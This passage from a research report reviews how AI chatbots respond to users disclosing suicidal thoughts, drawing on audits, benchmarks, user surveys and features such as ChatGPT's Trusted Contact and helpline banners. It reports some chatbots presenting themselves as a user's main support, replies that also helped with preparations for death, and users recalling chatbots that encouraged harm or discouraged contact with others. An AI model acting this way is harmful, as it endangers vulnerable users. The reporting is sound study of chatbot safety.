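| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 76.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 behaved in nearly opposite ways. Gemini kept recommending that the user contact other people and usually acknowledged its own limits, but it hardly ever asked whether the user was safe or offered to keep talking. No two of its 1,491 replies to refusals were identical, so it wasn't pasting in a stock message. Claude always asked about safety and offered to continue, but it almost never urged the user to contact anyone else.

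Both approaches have advantages. Gemini keeps reminding users that they can contact other people, and some may agree at the fourth or fifth request. But a chatbot that doesn't ask questions is less likely to learn that a user has already taken an overdose, and a user who gets the same recommendation ten times may close the app. Claude's approach may keep the user talking long enough to reveal that the danger is growing, but the chatbot has limited ways to act on that information. If the user writes that he has pills beside him, it can urge him to put them out of reach or to contact someone, and Claude Opus 5.5 seldom did either.

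Claude's 100% for safety questions rests on only about one reply per conversation, because the script changed the subject as soon as a referral disappeared. Claude Opus 5.5 had not given up on outside help either, since it raised the subject again in 76.0% of conversations once the user wanted to talk about something else. A good helper might accept a refusal, ask what stands in the way, and come back to the referral a few minutes later. The audit would give that helper a persistence of zero if the reply with the question recommended nobody. A low score therefore does not prove poor care, though it is worrying after a statement of intent.

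GPT-5.6 Luna came closest to combining the two approaches. It withstood 8.17 refusals on average and nearly always asked about safety. It still did so in 90.7% of its replies after the subject changed, which might be unbearable for someone who wanted a rest from the topic.

None of the chatbots asked about barriers often. The overall rate, 2.0% of the replies that urged outside help, depends heavily on the three most persistent chatbots, which produced nearly half of those replies. But averaging the 17 chatbots equally still gives only about 3% of replies to refusals. GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 asked most often, at 12.2% and 9.0%. The count excludes replies that guessed at an obstacle and addressed it, such as by mentioning that a hotline is free and confidential. The Koko trial gives some reason to think asking helps, so this is probably the easiest of the audit's findings for an operator to act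 on.

Chatbots that dropped the referral sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, whereas gatekeeper training teaches helpers to connect the person to someone else. The rank correlation was −0.80, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. It was nearly as strong (−0.74) when Nepal and colleagues compared only the replies to the first refusal, so the pattern isn't just a product of the later refusals, in one of which the user says the chatbot is the only one they can talk to.

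This correlation is still the least reliable of the main results. A language model, Grok 4.3, coded the replies, and it agreed with a human coder less on this kind of self-presentation than on any of the other nine measures. In a sample of 200 replies, Grok found it in 35.0%, while three other models found it in 14.5% to 28.0% of the replies they could code. The 17 chatbots also come from only eight companies, and all four Claude models are among the least persistent, so a few companies' training choices could produce much of the correlation.

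### Newer versions

Nepal and colleagues tested two consecutive versions of five chatbots, and in every pair the newer version was less persistent in referring users. The decline was large only in the two OpenAI pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna was still referring after all ten refusals in 66.0% of conversations, compared with 20.7% for GPT-6 Luna. For the Sol models, the share fell from 54.7% to 26.0%. Both Claude pairs started near zero and had little room to fall. Gemini Flash fell from 9.94 to 9.33, but more than half of that drop came from conversations that ended because the newer version returned a blank reply.

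Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported more encouraging results in August 2026 after running more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they helped users connect with other people much more often than older models such as GPT-4o did.

The two results are compatible. Transluce compared models up to two years apart on whether they steer a user towards human support, while Nepal and colleagues compared neighbouring versions on whether they keep doing so when the user resists. A developer could make its models more likely to suggest human support but less likely to persist, particularly if it were training them to nag less. Nepal and colleagues can't say why persistence fell, and they recommend testing each new release separately. Six of their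 17 chatbots came out in September 2026, so the audit was current when they ran it, but it does not cover models released since.

One weakness of the audit is that Nepal and colleagues sent their messages through a developer interface, without the instructions and safety layers that a company may add in its own app. Transluce compared the two routes in its evaluation, using special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Apart from banners with crisis resources, the models were not generally safer in the apps. Tests through the developer interface may therefore be a fair guide to what the models write in the apps, though they leave out anything the app displays around the conversation.

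### Whether the number works

Chatbots have only recently become reliable at making a first referral. In *The Goldilocks Zone*, researchers put 30 suicide-related queries to each of five AI tools, and only 24% of the replies included a hotline number. Gemini gave one in 29 of its 30 replies, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave none. Many of these queries asked for information and disclosed nothing about the user, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 99.7%. But even in response to disclosures, only three of the seven chatbots in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* gave a specific number to call in an emergency.

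In 2025, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski sent 29 chatbots a series of messages that grew steadily more alarming, from feeling very depressed to being about to take a bottle of pills. Twenty-four of the chatbots were made for mental health support and five were general-purpose, according to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026). The researchers rated none of them adequate, 15 marginal and 14 inadequate. Of the 23 that recommended emergency care, 18 first gave a phone number for a different country. Even after the researchers told the chatbots which country they were writing from, only just over half gave the right number, according to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*.

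The finding about numbers is more useful than the ratings, which depend on a debatable standard. Pichowicz thinks a chatbot in this position should say "I cannot help you. Call professional help immediately." A chatbot that kept a frightened user talking while urging him to call might not meet that standard, although Kaveladze and colleagues would prefer it.

The Verge ran a similar check in December 2025. A journalist told several popular chatbots about thoughts of self-harm and asked for a hotline number. Only ChatGPT and Gemini gave suitable numbers on the first try, and they did so again when the journalist used software to appear to be in another country. In another test, on Crisis Now, ChatGPT's voice mode gave the Lifeline's old number instead of 988.

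The 2026 audit doesn't show whether this problem has gone away, because Nepal and colleagues recorded whether a referral named a specific service, not whether the number was correct, and they sent every message from Virginia. In one reply they quote from, Claude Opus 5 gave numbers for both the United States and the United Kingdom, plus a website for other countries. That works reasonably well when the model has no information about the user's location, but asking which country the user is in would work better.

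### How VERA-MH scores a conversation

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a free, automated safety test of the same name, developed by the mental health company Spring Health. One language model plays the user, following one of 100 invented profiles that specify traits such as age, suicide risk, isolation and openness about suicidal thoughts. Thirty profiles have high suicide risk, 30 medium, 30 low and ten none. The simulated user writes its own messages in response to the chatbot's, so no two conversations are the same. It can also leave if continuing seems unlikely to help, and many simulated users did so in apparent frustration.

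A second language model then judges the transcript by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. The answers produce a rating on each of five points:

- whether the chatbot detected possible risk;
- whether it asked directly about suicidal thoughts or safety;
- whether it guided the user to human care;
- whether it was supportive;
- whether it was clear about the limits of AI and avoided feeding harmful behaviour.

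The possible ratings are best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, and not relevant. For the third point, best practice in VERA-MH includes giving specific crisis resources and addressing what keeps the user from seeking help, something the chatbots in the audit rarely did. However, it doesn't systematically make users refuse to engage with resources. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) lists this refusal among the behaviours that future versions need to cover.

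Bentley and colleagues also checked the automated judge against six clinicians, who rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The judge's agreement with their majority view was 0.81. This is a big improvement on the first attempt, reported in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), where the judge matched clinicians' ratings only 41% to 60% of the time, depending on the point being rated, and the clinicians matched one another even less. Belli and colleagues attribute the improvement to replacing one long scoring guide with a sequence of narrow questions.

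Some of the disagreements behind the overall figure were serious. When two clinicians differed, most often one gave a rating of best practice and the other a rating of high potential for harm. They disagreed most about guiding users to human care, on 34% of ratings. The four language models tested as judges missed between 15% and 23% of the clinicians' ratings of potential harm. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, so clinicians from elsewhere might agree less. Every member of the research team holds shares in the company.

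The simulated users were less convincing than the judge. Clinicians rated the realism of their communication at 2.9 out of 5 on average, and the users were as open about suicidal thoughts as their profiles specified in only 36.5% of ratings. The developers have since tried to make the users less repetitive and increased the number of profiles from ten to 100, so these results are for an earlier version.

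VERA-MH scores only the chatbot's text, one conversation at a time. It does not count pop-ups or any process for alerting a human outside the chat. An operator that built a live connection to a crisis line would get credit only for what the chatbot wrote.

### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

In another recent benchmark, the largest gap was between noticing danger and acting on it. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages and agreed on what a good reply to each conversation should do, weighting each criterion by importance. The best model met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%. The median model nearly always avoided moralising (98.2%) but scored only 46.0% on calming the situation and 70.3% on pointing to suitable help.

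In 35.3% of the DistressBench conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one of the steps the clinicians wanted for connecting the user to help. Only 18% of these replies, or about 6% of the fully recognised crises, offered no route to a person at all, and in most of those cases the chatbot had offered one earlier in the conversation. DistressBench scores only the last reply, so a model loses credit if it gives a number early and does not repeat it, which could penalise it for respecting a user's refusal.

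The clinicians' model replies scored 98.7%, but a near-perfect score was almost guaranteed because a language model drafted them from the criteria used to score them, before the clinicians revised them. The comparison may therefore make the chatbots look further from good practice than they are. Rein and colleagues also have only weak evidence that the scores match clinicians' overall judgment of whether a reply was adequate.

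Axios' *Study* (2026), a news report on Transluce's evaluation, notes that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply. For example, a chatbot might tell the user to seek support and then help with practical preparations for death. Nepal and colleagues did not screen for such harmful content, so their audit would count this reply as a referral.

### A user who never picks up the phone

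The audit's 99.7% is probably a best case, because all 15 of its openings refer directly to death or suicide, and many people only hint at it. The company Mpathic tested models in 300 role plays written by clinicians and found that they generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, found that chatbots came close to experts' judgment at the extremes of risk but could not reliably distinguish the levels in between.

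A real person who turns down a hotline may also explain why, for example that his last call ended with police at the door, and a capable chatbot could respond to that. The scripted user refuses ten times without mentioning such an obstacle and ignores nearly every question. If a chatbot asks what makes calling hard, the next message is another stock refusal or a remark about castles. The audit can therefore measure how often chatbots ask about barriers, but not how well they would use the answers.

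The script also can't show whether persistence drives users away, because the scripted user stays for all ten refusals, however irritating the replies, whereas a real person could leave after the second. The most persistent chatbot could send the fewest people to a crisis line if repetition drives them away, or the most if it wears down their reluctance. Nepal and colleagues leave open how persistent a chatbot should be, and more scripted conversations could not answer that. It would take a study that follows real users and finds out which of them contacted someone.

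## What people who use AI in a crisis report and prefer

No one has yet followed real users from a chatbot's referral to what they do next. The closest substitute is to ask them afterwards, as several recent surveys and interview studies have done.

The most detailed study is by Varadarajan and colleagues. They gathered 3.3 million posts from 33 Reddit communities, used software to find 2,008 that seemed to mention both AI and severe distress, and read 230 of them closely. They then based a survey on the recurring themes. Their coders often disagreed about which theme a passage belonged to, so the posts are more useful for suggesting questions than for estimating how common each theme is.

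The survey covered 202 American adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. In the same period, each had experienced at least one of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, a need for emergency or inpatient care, or symptoms of or treatment for a diagnosed mental health condition. About half (51.5%) had wished to be dead or thought of killing themselves.

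### Why they chose a chatbot

The most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person, which 62.4% selected, followed by fear of being judged or misunderstood (53.0%). Fewer said that professional help cost too much (30.7%) or was not available soon enough (29.2%). Most (71.3%) were already in therapy, on psychiatric medication, or both.

When asked for their most important reason for using AI, 49.0% of people gave one about other people and 18.8% gave one about cost or delay. Part of that gap arises because the survey listed four reasons of the first kind and only two of the second. Still, worry about burdening others was the most common single answer, at 17.8%. Only 40.1% said they had no one they trusted to talk to, so people with this worry often did have someone.

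A smaller group (21.3%) feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant had a husband with Alzheimer's disease and nobody to look after him during a hospital stay. A hotline number from a chatbot does not solve that problem.

Ajmani and colleagues found the same reasons in different proportions. In May and June 2025, they recruited 53 respondents through the website and newsletter of the nonprofit Mental Health America and asked each to write about one memorable time they had turned to AI in a crisis. In their answers, 33% mentioned fear of judgment, 32% said they could not reach a professional or someone they knew at the time, and 26% said they did not want to be a burden. The respondents wrote in their own words, so a reason counted only if they thought to mention it. A third of all respondents had household incomes below $30,000, which may be why access mattered more.

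In Belgium, *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 349 people who used chatbots for their mental health, though not necessarily in a crisis. Among the 73 students, the most common reason for using a chatbot was its constant availability (63%), and 46.6% found a chatbot easier to talk to than a person. Of the 42 students who had ever been in psychological treatment, 35 had not told their therapist about the chatbot. Not telling others seems common. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* weighted its sample to represent young Americans and found that 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody.

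Someone who turns to a chatbot in a crisis may already have a therapist who doesn't know about the conversation. Gould and colleagues found that crisis-line callers were about four times as likely to follow a referral back to a provider they knew as to a new one. A chatbot may therefore do more good by asking "Do you already see someone?" than by giving another phone number, and it could then help the user write a message to that person.

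### What they did next

After the conversation, 20% of Ajmani and colleagues' 53 respondents sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer, so about 20 people turned to another person. Another 22% tried a coping exercise the chatbot had suggested, and 16% went to sleep. Nobody reported contacting a helpline, although chatbots had recommended one to at least some of them. One respondent complained that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to bed without calling.

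Ajmani and colleagues conclude that a chatbot can act as a bridge to human support, and that referring people to a helpline does not get them to use it. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the chatbot caused anyone to seek help. One respondent, who called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge", rang their regular therapist in the morning, but might have done so anyway. The helpline finding is also uncertain, because a count of zero among 53 people is compatible with a true rate of helpline use of up to about 6%. Only four respondents described active suicidal thoughts, and more than half had never tried a helpline.

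Ajmani and colleagues recommend "bridge conversations" instead of a bare referral. In these, the chatbot helps the user pick one person to contact and work out what to say. Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues make a similar case for chatbots as community helpers, but the two papers are not independent, because Kaveladze and Ghosh worked on both. Half of the Ajmani study's authors worked for Microsoft, and its 16 interviews were with clinicians and advocates, not users.

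In a survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 89.1% of respondents had had a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support, but these suggestions had no detectable association with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds of having contacted someone the respondent trusted (2.00, 1.34 to 3.49).

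The first association could hide a real benefit if chatbots recommend professionals most often to the people least willing to see one. The second could reflect reverse causation, since a chatbot may suggest contacting a sister because the user mentioned her. The contrast is still a good reason to test the two kinds of suggestion against each other.

### How a hotline number comes across

In the Varadarajan survey, 80.3% of people who had received a referral from a chatbot said a chatbot should suggest professional or crisis support, 18.0% said it depends, and 1.7% said it should not. The paper's text gives the first figure as 97.9%, but that does not match its full table of answers. By contrast, 64.4% of people who had received generic or repetitive replies said a chatbot should not respond that way.

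People complained about generic replies before today's chatbots existed. For *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2025), Taher, Stahl and colleagues interviewed 15 people in the UK who had used mental health apps and websites. Eleven had found emergency numbers in them. One participant, who used a chatbot for postnatal depression, said the crisis information felt "almost like a boilerplate that they put in every conversation." Another, who had used an online programme for depression, said the numbers for the charities Mind and Samaritans had been useful once or twice when she felt troubled at night.

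People who had found the app helpful tended to welcome the crisis numbers, while those it had frustrated saw them as box-ticking. Taher and colleagues infer that users' feelings about the app shape how they take a referral. With so few interviews, the referral could also have shaped how users felt about the app, but the inference is plausible. If it is right, rewriting the crisis message would help only to a limited extent when the preceding conversation had gone badly. Taher and colleagues suggest that the message should state what the app cannot do and describe what each service offers.

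*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports more pointed objections. The study examined what happens when chatbots refuse to discuss something, and included interviews with six users and ten mental health professionals. One user, who said 988 had once checked her location, avoided the line because she feared a police visit. Another felt "infantilized" by advice to see a doctor because he already knew he could. A third, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, was angry when ChatGPT told him to get help, but later decided it had been right and wished he had listened sooner.

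The professionals mostly favoured referring people anyway, because they did not trust a chatbot to handle a crisis. But one of them said that giving only a number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them". She would ask the user whether they were more likely to use 988 or Crisis Text Line. This takes one sentence and gives the user a decision to make rather than an instruction they could ignore.

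### Six replies to one disclosure

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked their 202 participants to imagine that someone tells a chatbot, "I'm thinking about killing myself, and part of me wants to do it." Participants ranked six possible replies from most to least appropriate.

| Reply | Side of the preference score | Nearest kind of help |
|---|---|---|
| Show standard crisis resources at once | Resources or handoff | Signposting |
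| Acknowledge the person, then show standard crisis resources | Resources or handoff | Signposting |
| Connect the person to a human at once | Resources or handoff | Warm transfer, if someone stays until contact is made |
| Ask a few safety and context questions, then give tailored resources | Engagement | Tailored referral |
| Ask what kind of help the person wants, and stay present while offering options | Engagement | Tailored referral |
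| Continue the conversation, and give resources only on request or in clear danger | Engagement | None at first |

Overall, people ranked acknowledging the person and then showing resources first, ahead of showing resources immediately. They were divided on immediate connection to a human, which hardly any chatbot can offer. 21.8% ranked it first and 24.8% ranked it last, whereas random ranking would have put each figure at about 17%. This split supports offering a live connection as a choice rather than imposing it.

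To compare groups, Varadarajan and colleagues gave each person a preference score, equal to their average rank for the three engagement replies minus their average rank for the three resource-or-handoff replies. Rank 1 is best, so a positive score means the person favoured resources or a handoff. Scores can range from −3 to +3.

People with no suicidal thoughts in the past year preferred the resource-or-handoff replies, ranking them at 2.85 on average and the engagement replies at 4.15 (lower is better), a gap of 1.30. The gap was 0.54 among people with any suicidal thoughts in that year and 0.07 among those with two or more risk markers, a category the paper does not define. In this highest-risk group, both kinds of reply had an average rank of about 3.5. Varadarajan and colleagues point out that the people who would most readily be escalated under guidelines are the least keen on it.

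The decline is large, but a score near zero means the group has no overall preference, not that it rejects handoffs. The group could also be split between people who strongly want a handoff and people who strongly oppose one. Two of the three replies on the handoff side only show a phone number, so the highest-risk group may be tired of hotline numbers rather than unwilling to talk to a person. Two of the three engagement replies also lead to outside help. Someone who ranks tailored resources first is asking for a better referral, much like the one a 988 counsellor gives after asking about the caller's situation.

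Participants also judged what was appropriate for "someone" rather than what they would want for themselves. People who have been suicidal probably drew on their own experience, but a person can think a live connection is appropriate for a stranger and still hang up when they are the one being connected.

### Who is missing from the samples

Everyone in the two main surveys had used AI for support, which probably helps explain why they found it easy to approach. Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, instead recruited 58 people because they had significant depression or anxiety. As a group, they were less inclined to take suicidal thoughts to a chatbot than to friends and family or to professionals. The reluctance to involve other people may therefore be typical of people who choose chatbots rather than of everyone at risk.

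The people who volunteered may be unusual even among chatbot users. Ajmani and colleagues' respondents were readers of a mental health charity's material, and 79.2% were satisfied with the conversation they described. Someone who called 988 after a chatbot gave them the number, and then thought no more about the chatbot, is less likely to answer an invitation to a study of people who use AI in a crisis. That would make referrals look less effective than they are.

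People who died could not take part. Some of them may have kept talking to a chatbot when they needed a person, and others may have called for help and received a poor response, so their absence could make either preference look safer than it is. People too unwell to complete a long questionnaire are also missing, and they are among those for whom a handoff matters most.

Survivors' satisfaction is a poor guide to safety for another reason. In the Varadarajan survey, people who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported about the same benefits from AI as everyone else, but more harm. Two-thirds of those with active suicidal thoughts said a chatbot had at least once encouraged something harmful, discouraged them from talking to others, or reinforced an unfounded belief, compared with 44.1% of people without active thoughts. Respondents were recalling up to a year of conversations,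 and those in more distress may have had different conversations or remembered them differently.

### Reluctance as information or as a symptom

If people at higher risk are less keen on a handoff, an operator has to decide how much weight to give their preference. One view is that they are reluctant because of faults in the handoff they are offered. They may know more than other people about what escalation involves, having been through a hospital stay or a police visit. Their objections are often specific, as were those of Koko's users, who named what kept them from calling. An operator can address many of these objections, so on this view a lower preference score is a reason to build a different handoff.

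The other view is that suicidal thinking itself produces the reluctance, as research on help negation suggests. The wish not to be a burden is particularly suspect because, in one prominent theory of suicide, the belief that others would be better off without you is a cause of suicidal desire. A chatbot that accepts "I don't want to worry anyone" at face value may therefore be accepting part of the illness. Varadarajan and colleagues also cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help them, though these did not involve suicidal crises or unsafe relationships. One man's later wish that he had listened to ChatGPT is a small piece of evidence for this view.

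The ranking exercise fits the first view somewhat better than a refusal during a crisis would, because the answers are closer to advance wishes. Participants answered a survey about an imagined person, and many had had their suicidal thoughts months earlier. But 43.1% of the full sample had scored in the range for serious distress over the previous month, so some may have answered while still unwell.

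Both views lead to the same advice for most conversations, which is to ask the man in Ohio what puts him off and look for a person he would be willing to talk to. His preference is a good guide to whom he talks to, by what channel, and how much he has to say, but it is much less reliable for judging whether he is in danger.

The views conflict when someone in immediate danger refuses every kind of contact and the operator can act without consent. A survey of preferences cannot settle that case. Asking people what they want during a crisis and again some weeks later would help, because a refusal deserves more weight if most people still endorse it than if most regret it. The follow-up would still leave out people who had died.

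## Assistants that remember users or alert another person

OpenAI's Trusted Contact lets adult ChatGPT users choose in advance someone the company may alert in a crisis, which is one way to respect their wishes. Other features carry notes from one chat to the next, warn a parent, or let users reach a helpline with one tap. Operators have published much more about how these features work than about what happened to the people who used them.

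### Trusted Contact, from invitation to alert

Trusted Contact requires both the user and the contact to agree. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings and gives that person's email address and, ideally, phone number. The contact receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline or don't answer, the user can choose someone else. The feature works on personal accounts but not in ChatGPT's shared workspaces for businesses and universities.

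The feature does not take effect until the contact accepts, so the man in Ohio would gain little by signing up at 2 a.m. during a crisis, when his sister would probably be asleep.

Once a user's chosen contact has accepted the role, OpenAI's software can flag a conversation about suicide. According to OpenAI's May 2026 announcement of the feature, when ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, it also encourages the user to reach out directly and suggests ways to begin. This may be the most useful step for someone who has been putting off a message to his sister, because he can reach her first and tell her as much as he wants.

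OpenAI promises not to send the conversation to a human reviewer unless the user has received this notice, so users should always know that an alert is possible. The notice also gives reluctant users time to take back what they wrote. Users can remove their contact at any time, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether removing it after the notice would stop the alert.

If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact gets a message by email, text, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app. OpenAI's sample message includes the user's name, a mention of a recent conversation about suicide, and a request to reach out. It doesn't indicate how urgent the danger is, so his sister couldn't tell whether he had written that he was tired of living or that he would act that night.

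OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises a contact who has been alerted to ask the user plainly about suicide, offer to call or text a crisis line together, and agree on a time to check in again. It says a contact who can't reach the user should try another channel or another person the user trusts, and call the emergency services if they think the user is in immediate danger. OpenAI is in effect asking the contact to provide the warm handoff and follow-up that ChatGPT cannot. The contact may have no training beyond a help page but, unlike a 988 counsellor, probably knows where the user lives.

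A trusted contact who has accepted the role but no longer wants it can write to OpenAI's support team. OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* says removal may take up to a week. An alert during that time could go to someone who has already asked to be removed.

Many users may not know that the feature exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that its reporter, who already used ChatGPT, had never seen a prompt to set it up, and neither had her editor. A colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it either. When she asked, ChatGPT first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature doesn't yet work in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone typing about suicidal thoughts. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

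Suggesting the feature only then is probably too late for many people. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that people in her focus groups, who had struggled with suicidal thoughts or survived attempts, wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, expects more reluctance from people who have never told anyone, since people who are seriously suicidal often believe they are a burden. Offering the feature to every new user, as the prevention researcher Holly Wilcox would prefer, would take little effort and reach some people before they feel that way.

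Even then, it would not help people who have nobody to name, a sizeable minority in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues.

### Alerts to parents and emergency services

OpenAI began alerting parents in September 2025, eight months before it launched Trusted Contact. The alerts are on by default once a parent and teenager link their accounts, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*. Trained reviewers check what the software flags, and the parent receives a warning and resources, but no transcript. OpenAI's description doesn't mention notifying the teenager before the alert is sent, although adults with a Trusted Contact are notified first.

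Teenagers can unlink their accounts at any time, and OpenAI then tells the parent. The alerts also stop when OpenAI identifies the user as 18 or older. After that, nobody is alerted unless the user sets up a Trusted Contact.

Meta introduced similar alerts in July 2026 for parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account. A dedicated AI system looks through the teenager's chats with Meta AI, the company's chatbot, and a person reviews every chat it flags. Meta alerts the parent even if the teenager's intent is unclear, according to its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026). OpenAI made the same choice because it considers some false alarms better than silence, according to its *Introducing parental controls* (2025).

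Meta also lets supervising parents routinely see up to ten topics from their teenager's chats over the past seven days, but not the messages themselves, according to its *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. Teenagers can see the same list.

Unlike a hotline, a parent can sit with a child all night or lock up medicines. But a teenager whose distress comes from a violent father needs help from a different adult. Under California's SB 1119, a parental alert counts towards an operator's duties only if it doesn't risk serious harm to the child. Neither OpenAI nor Meta describes a way to check for this risk before alerting a parent.

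Meta is building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation suggests that a user, adult or teenager, is at imminent risk of suicide. When Saltz and Leibowicz compared company practices in February 2026, they knew of no chatbot company that reported such cases to the police. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it was working out when to contact the police or other emergency services about a teenager, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent. Its current help page for parents doesn't mention this step.

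Meta already alerts emergency services to Facebook and Instagram posts that suggest a credible risk of suicide, and it made more than 19,000 such reports in 2025. It doesn't say how many of the people reported were in danger, whether responders found them, or how the visits ended. A chatbot conversation is also more private than a post, and the user may have told nobody else. A 988 counsellor has to try less invasive options before sending emergency services, and a supervisor reviews every dispatch. Meta's brief announcement describes no equivalent steps.

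### Helplines inside the chat

The most common feature is a panel of helplines. For Claude, Anthropic uses a directory of services in more than 170 countries, which the company ThroughLine checks and maintains. Claude's helpline banner doesn't reappear for about two hours after a user sees it, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. The man in Ohio would therefore see it once in his 25 minutes.

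*An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) announced a different design for Google's Gemini, a panel from which users can call, text or chat with a hotline or open its website. Once the panel has appeared, the option stays visible for the rest of the conversation. This seems better for someone who refuses at first, because they can change their mind later without asking for the number, and the chatbot doesn't have to keep repeating it. Neither company appears to have published how many people use its panel.

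Google also promised $30 million over three years to helplines around the world, which partly meets Whiteside's demand that chatbot companies pay for the people who answer. The sum is small compared with the more than $1.5 billion in funding for 988 alone.

Anthropic's banner also links to a safety plan tool from Koko, the organisation behind the 2017 trial of barrier messages. The plan takes about five minutes and needs no account. Anthropic sends nothing about the user to Koko or the helplines. This protects people who fear exposure, but users have to explain themselves again.

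Anthropic's published protocol for suicide and self-harm does not describe any alert to a friend or relative. Its banner also appears when a user is worried about someone else or is writing fiction about suicide. A simple count of banners, like the one California will require of companion chatbots from 2027, could therefore greatly overstate the number of users at risk.

The nonprofit Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews technology for families, tested Claude in March using accounts that represented teenagers. It found that Claude let users call or text 988 from the platform and held firm when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject. This seems to conflict with the audit by Nepal and colleagues, in which Claude models usually dropped the referral when a user first refused it. But Common Sense Media tested the consumer product, including its banner, while Nepal and colleagues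 tested newer models through a developer interface. "Holding firm" could also mean refusing harmful requests rather than repeating a referral.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. Newer models have since replaced both. The tests assess what the model writes, so they can't measure whether anyone would have called a helpline.

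The table compares what the four companies describe.

| Chatbot | Help shown in the chat | Who else the company may alert | Whether a person reviews first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Local helplines | A contact the adult user has chosen, or a teenager's linked parent | Yes |
| Claude | Banner with helplines and a safety plan | Nobody described | Not applicable |
| Gemini | Panel for calling, texting or chatting with a hotline | Nobody described | Not applicable |
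| Meta AI | For teenagers, helplines and advice to tell a trusted adult | A teenager's supervising parent; emergency services planned for all ages | Yes for parents; not stated for emergency services |

### What the products remember

ChatGPT's memory draws on saved memories and details from past chats. According to OpenAI, saved memories are notes that ChatGPT keeps until the user deletes them, while details from past chats can change as the product updates what seems helpful.

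An assistant's ordinary memory is supposed to leave out most crisis disclosures. OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks it to. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) reported Anthropic's August 2026 announcement that Claude would leave health and other sensitive subjects out of its memory by default. Users who don't want to keep explaining themselves can let Claude remember those subjects, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

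These defaults stop the assistant from bringing up a user's earlier suicidal thoughts while they are drafting a report for work. They also make the assistant forget selectively. On Tuesday evening, it might remember that the man in Ohio has a dog but not that he talked about killing himself the night before.

ChatGPT may still remember sensitive information that users share. OpenAI warns users about this, as Garimella notes in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, a study of stored memories. Claude can also search a user's past chats, and Anthropic says that turning memory off for one chat doesn't hide that chat from later searches.

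OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to give ChatGPT relevant context from earlier conversations. A separate model writes these notes, and ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time but hasn't said how long. OpenAI reports that in its tests across separate conversations, the notes and related training increased safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. It didn't publish the rates before and after, so the increase could be from about 20% to 28% or from about 60% to 83%.

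The tests also measured caution more than continuity. OpenAI's examples of a safe response include calming the situation and refusing to give dangerous details, but not asking whether the user ever texted his sister. A note about what he agreed to do would help an assistant ask this more than a note about how much danger he seemed to be in.

To delete a disclosure from ChatGPT, a user may have to delete both the conversation and any saved memory made from it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Even with memory turned off, safety features may still use limited information from earlier chats, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. A temporary chat becomes an ordinary one if the user saves it.

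Claude's incognito chats stay out of the user's history and Claude's memory, but Anthropic keeps them for 30 days by default, according to its *Use incognito chats*. So an assistant should not tell a frightened user that what he writes will be deleted when he closes the window.

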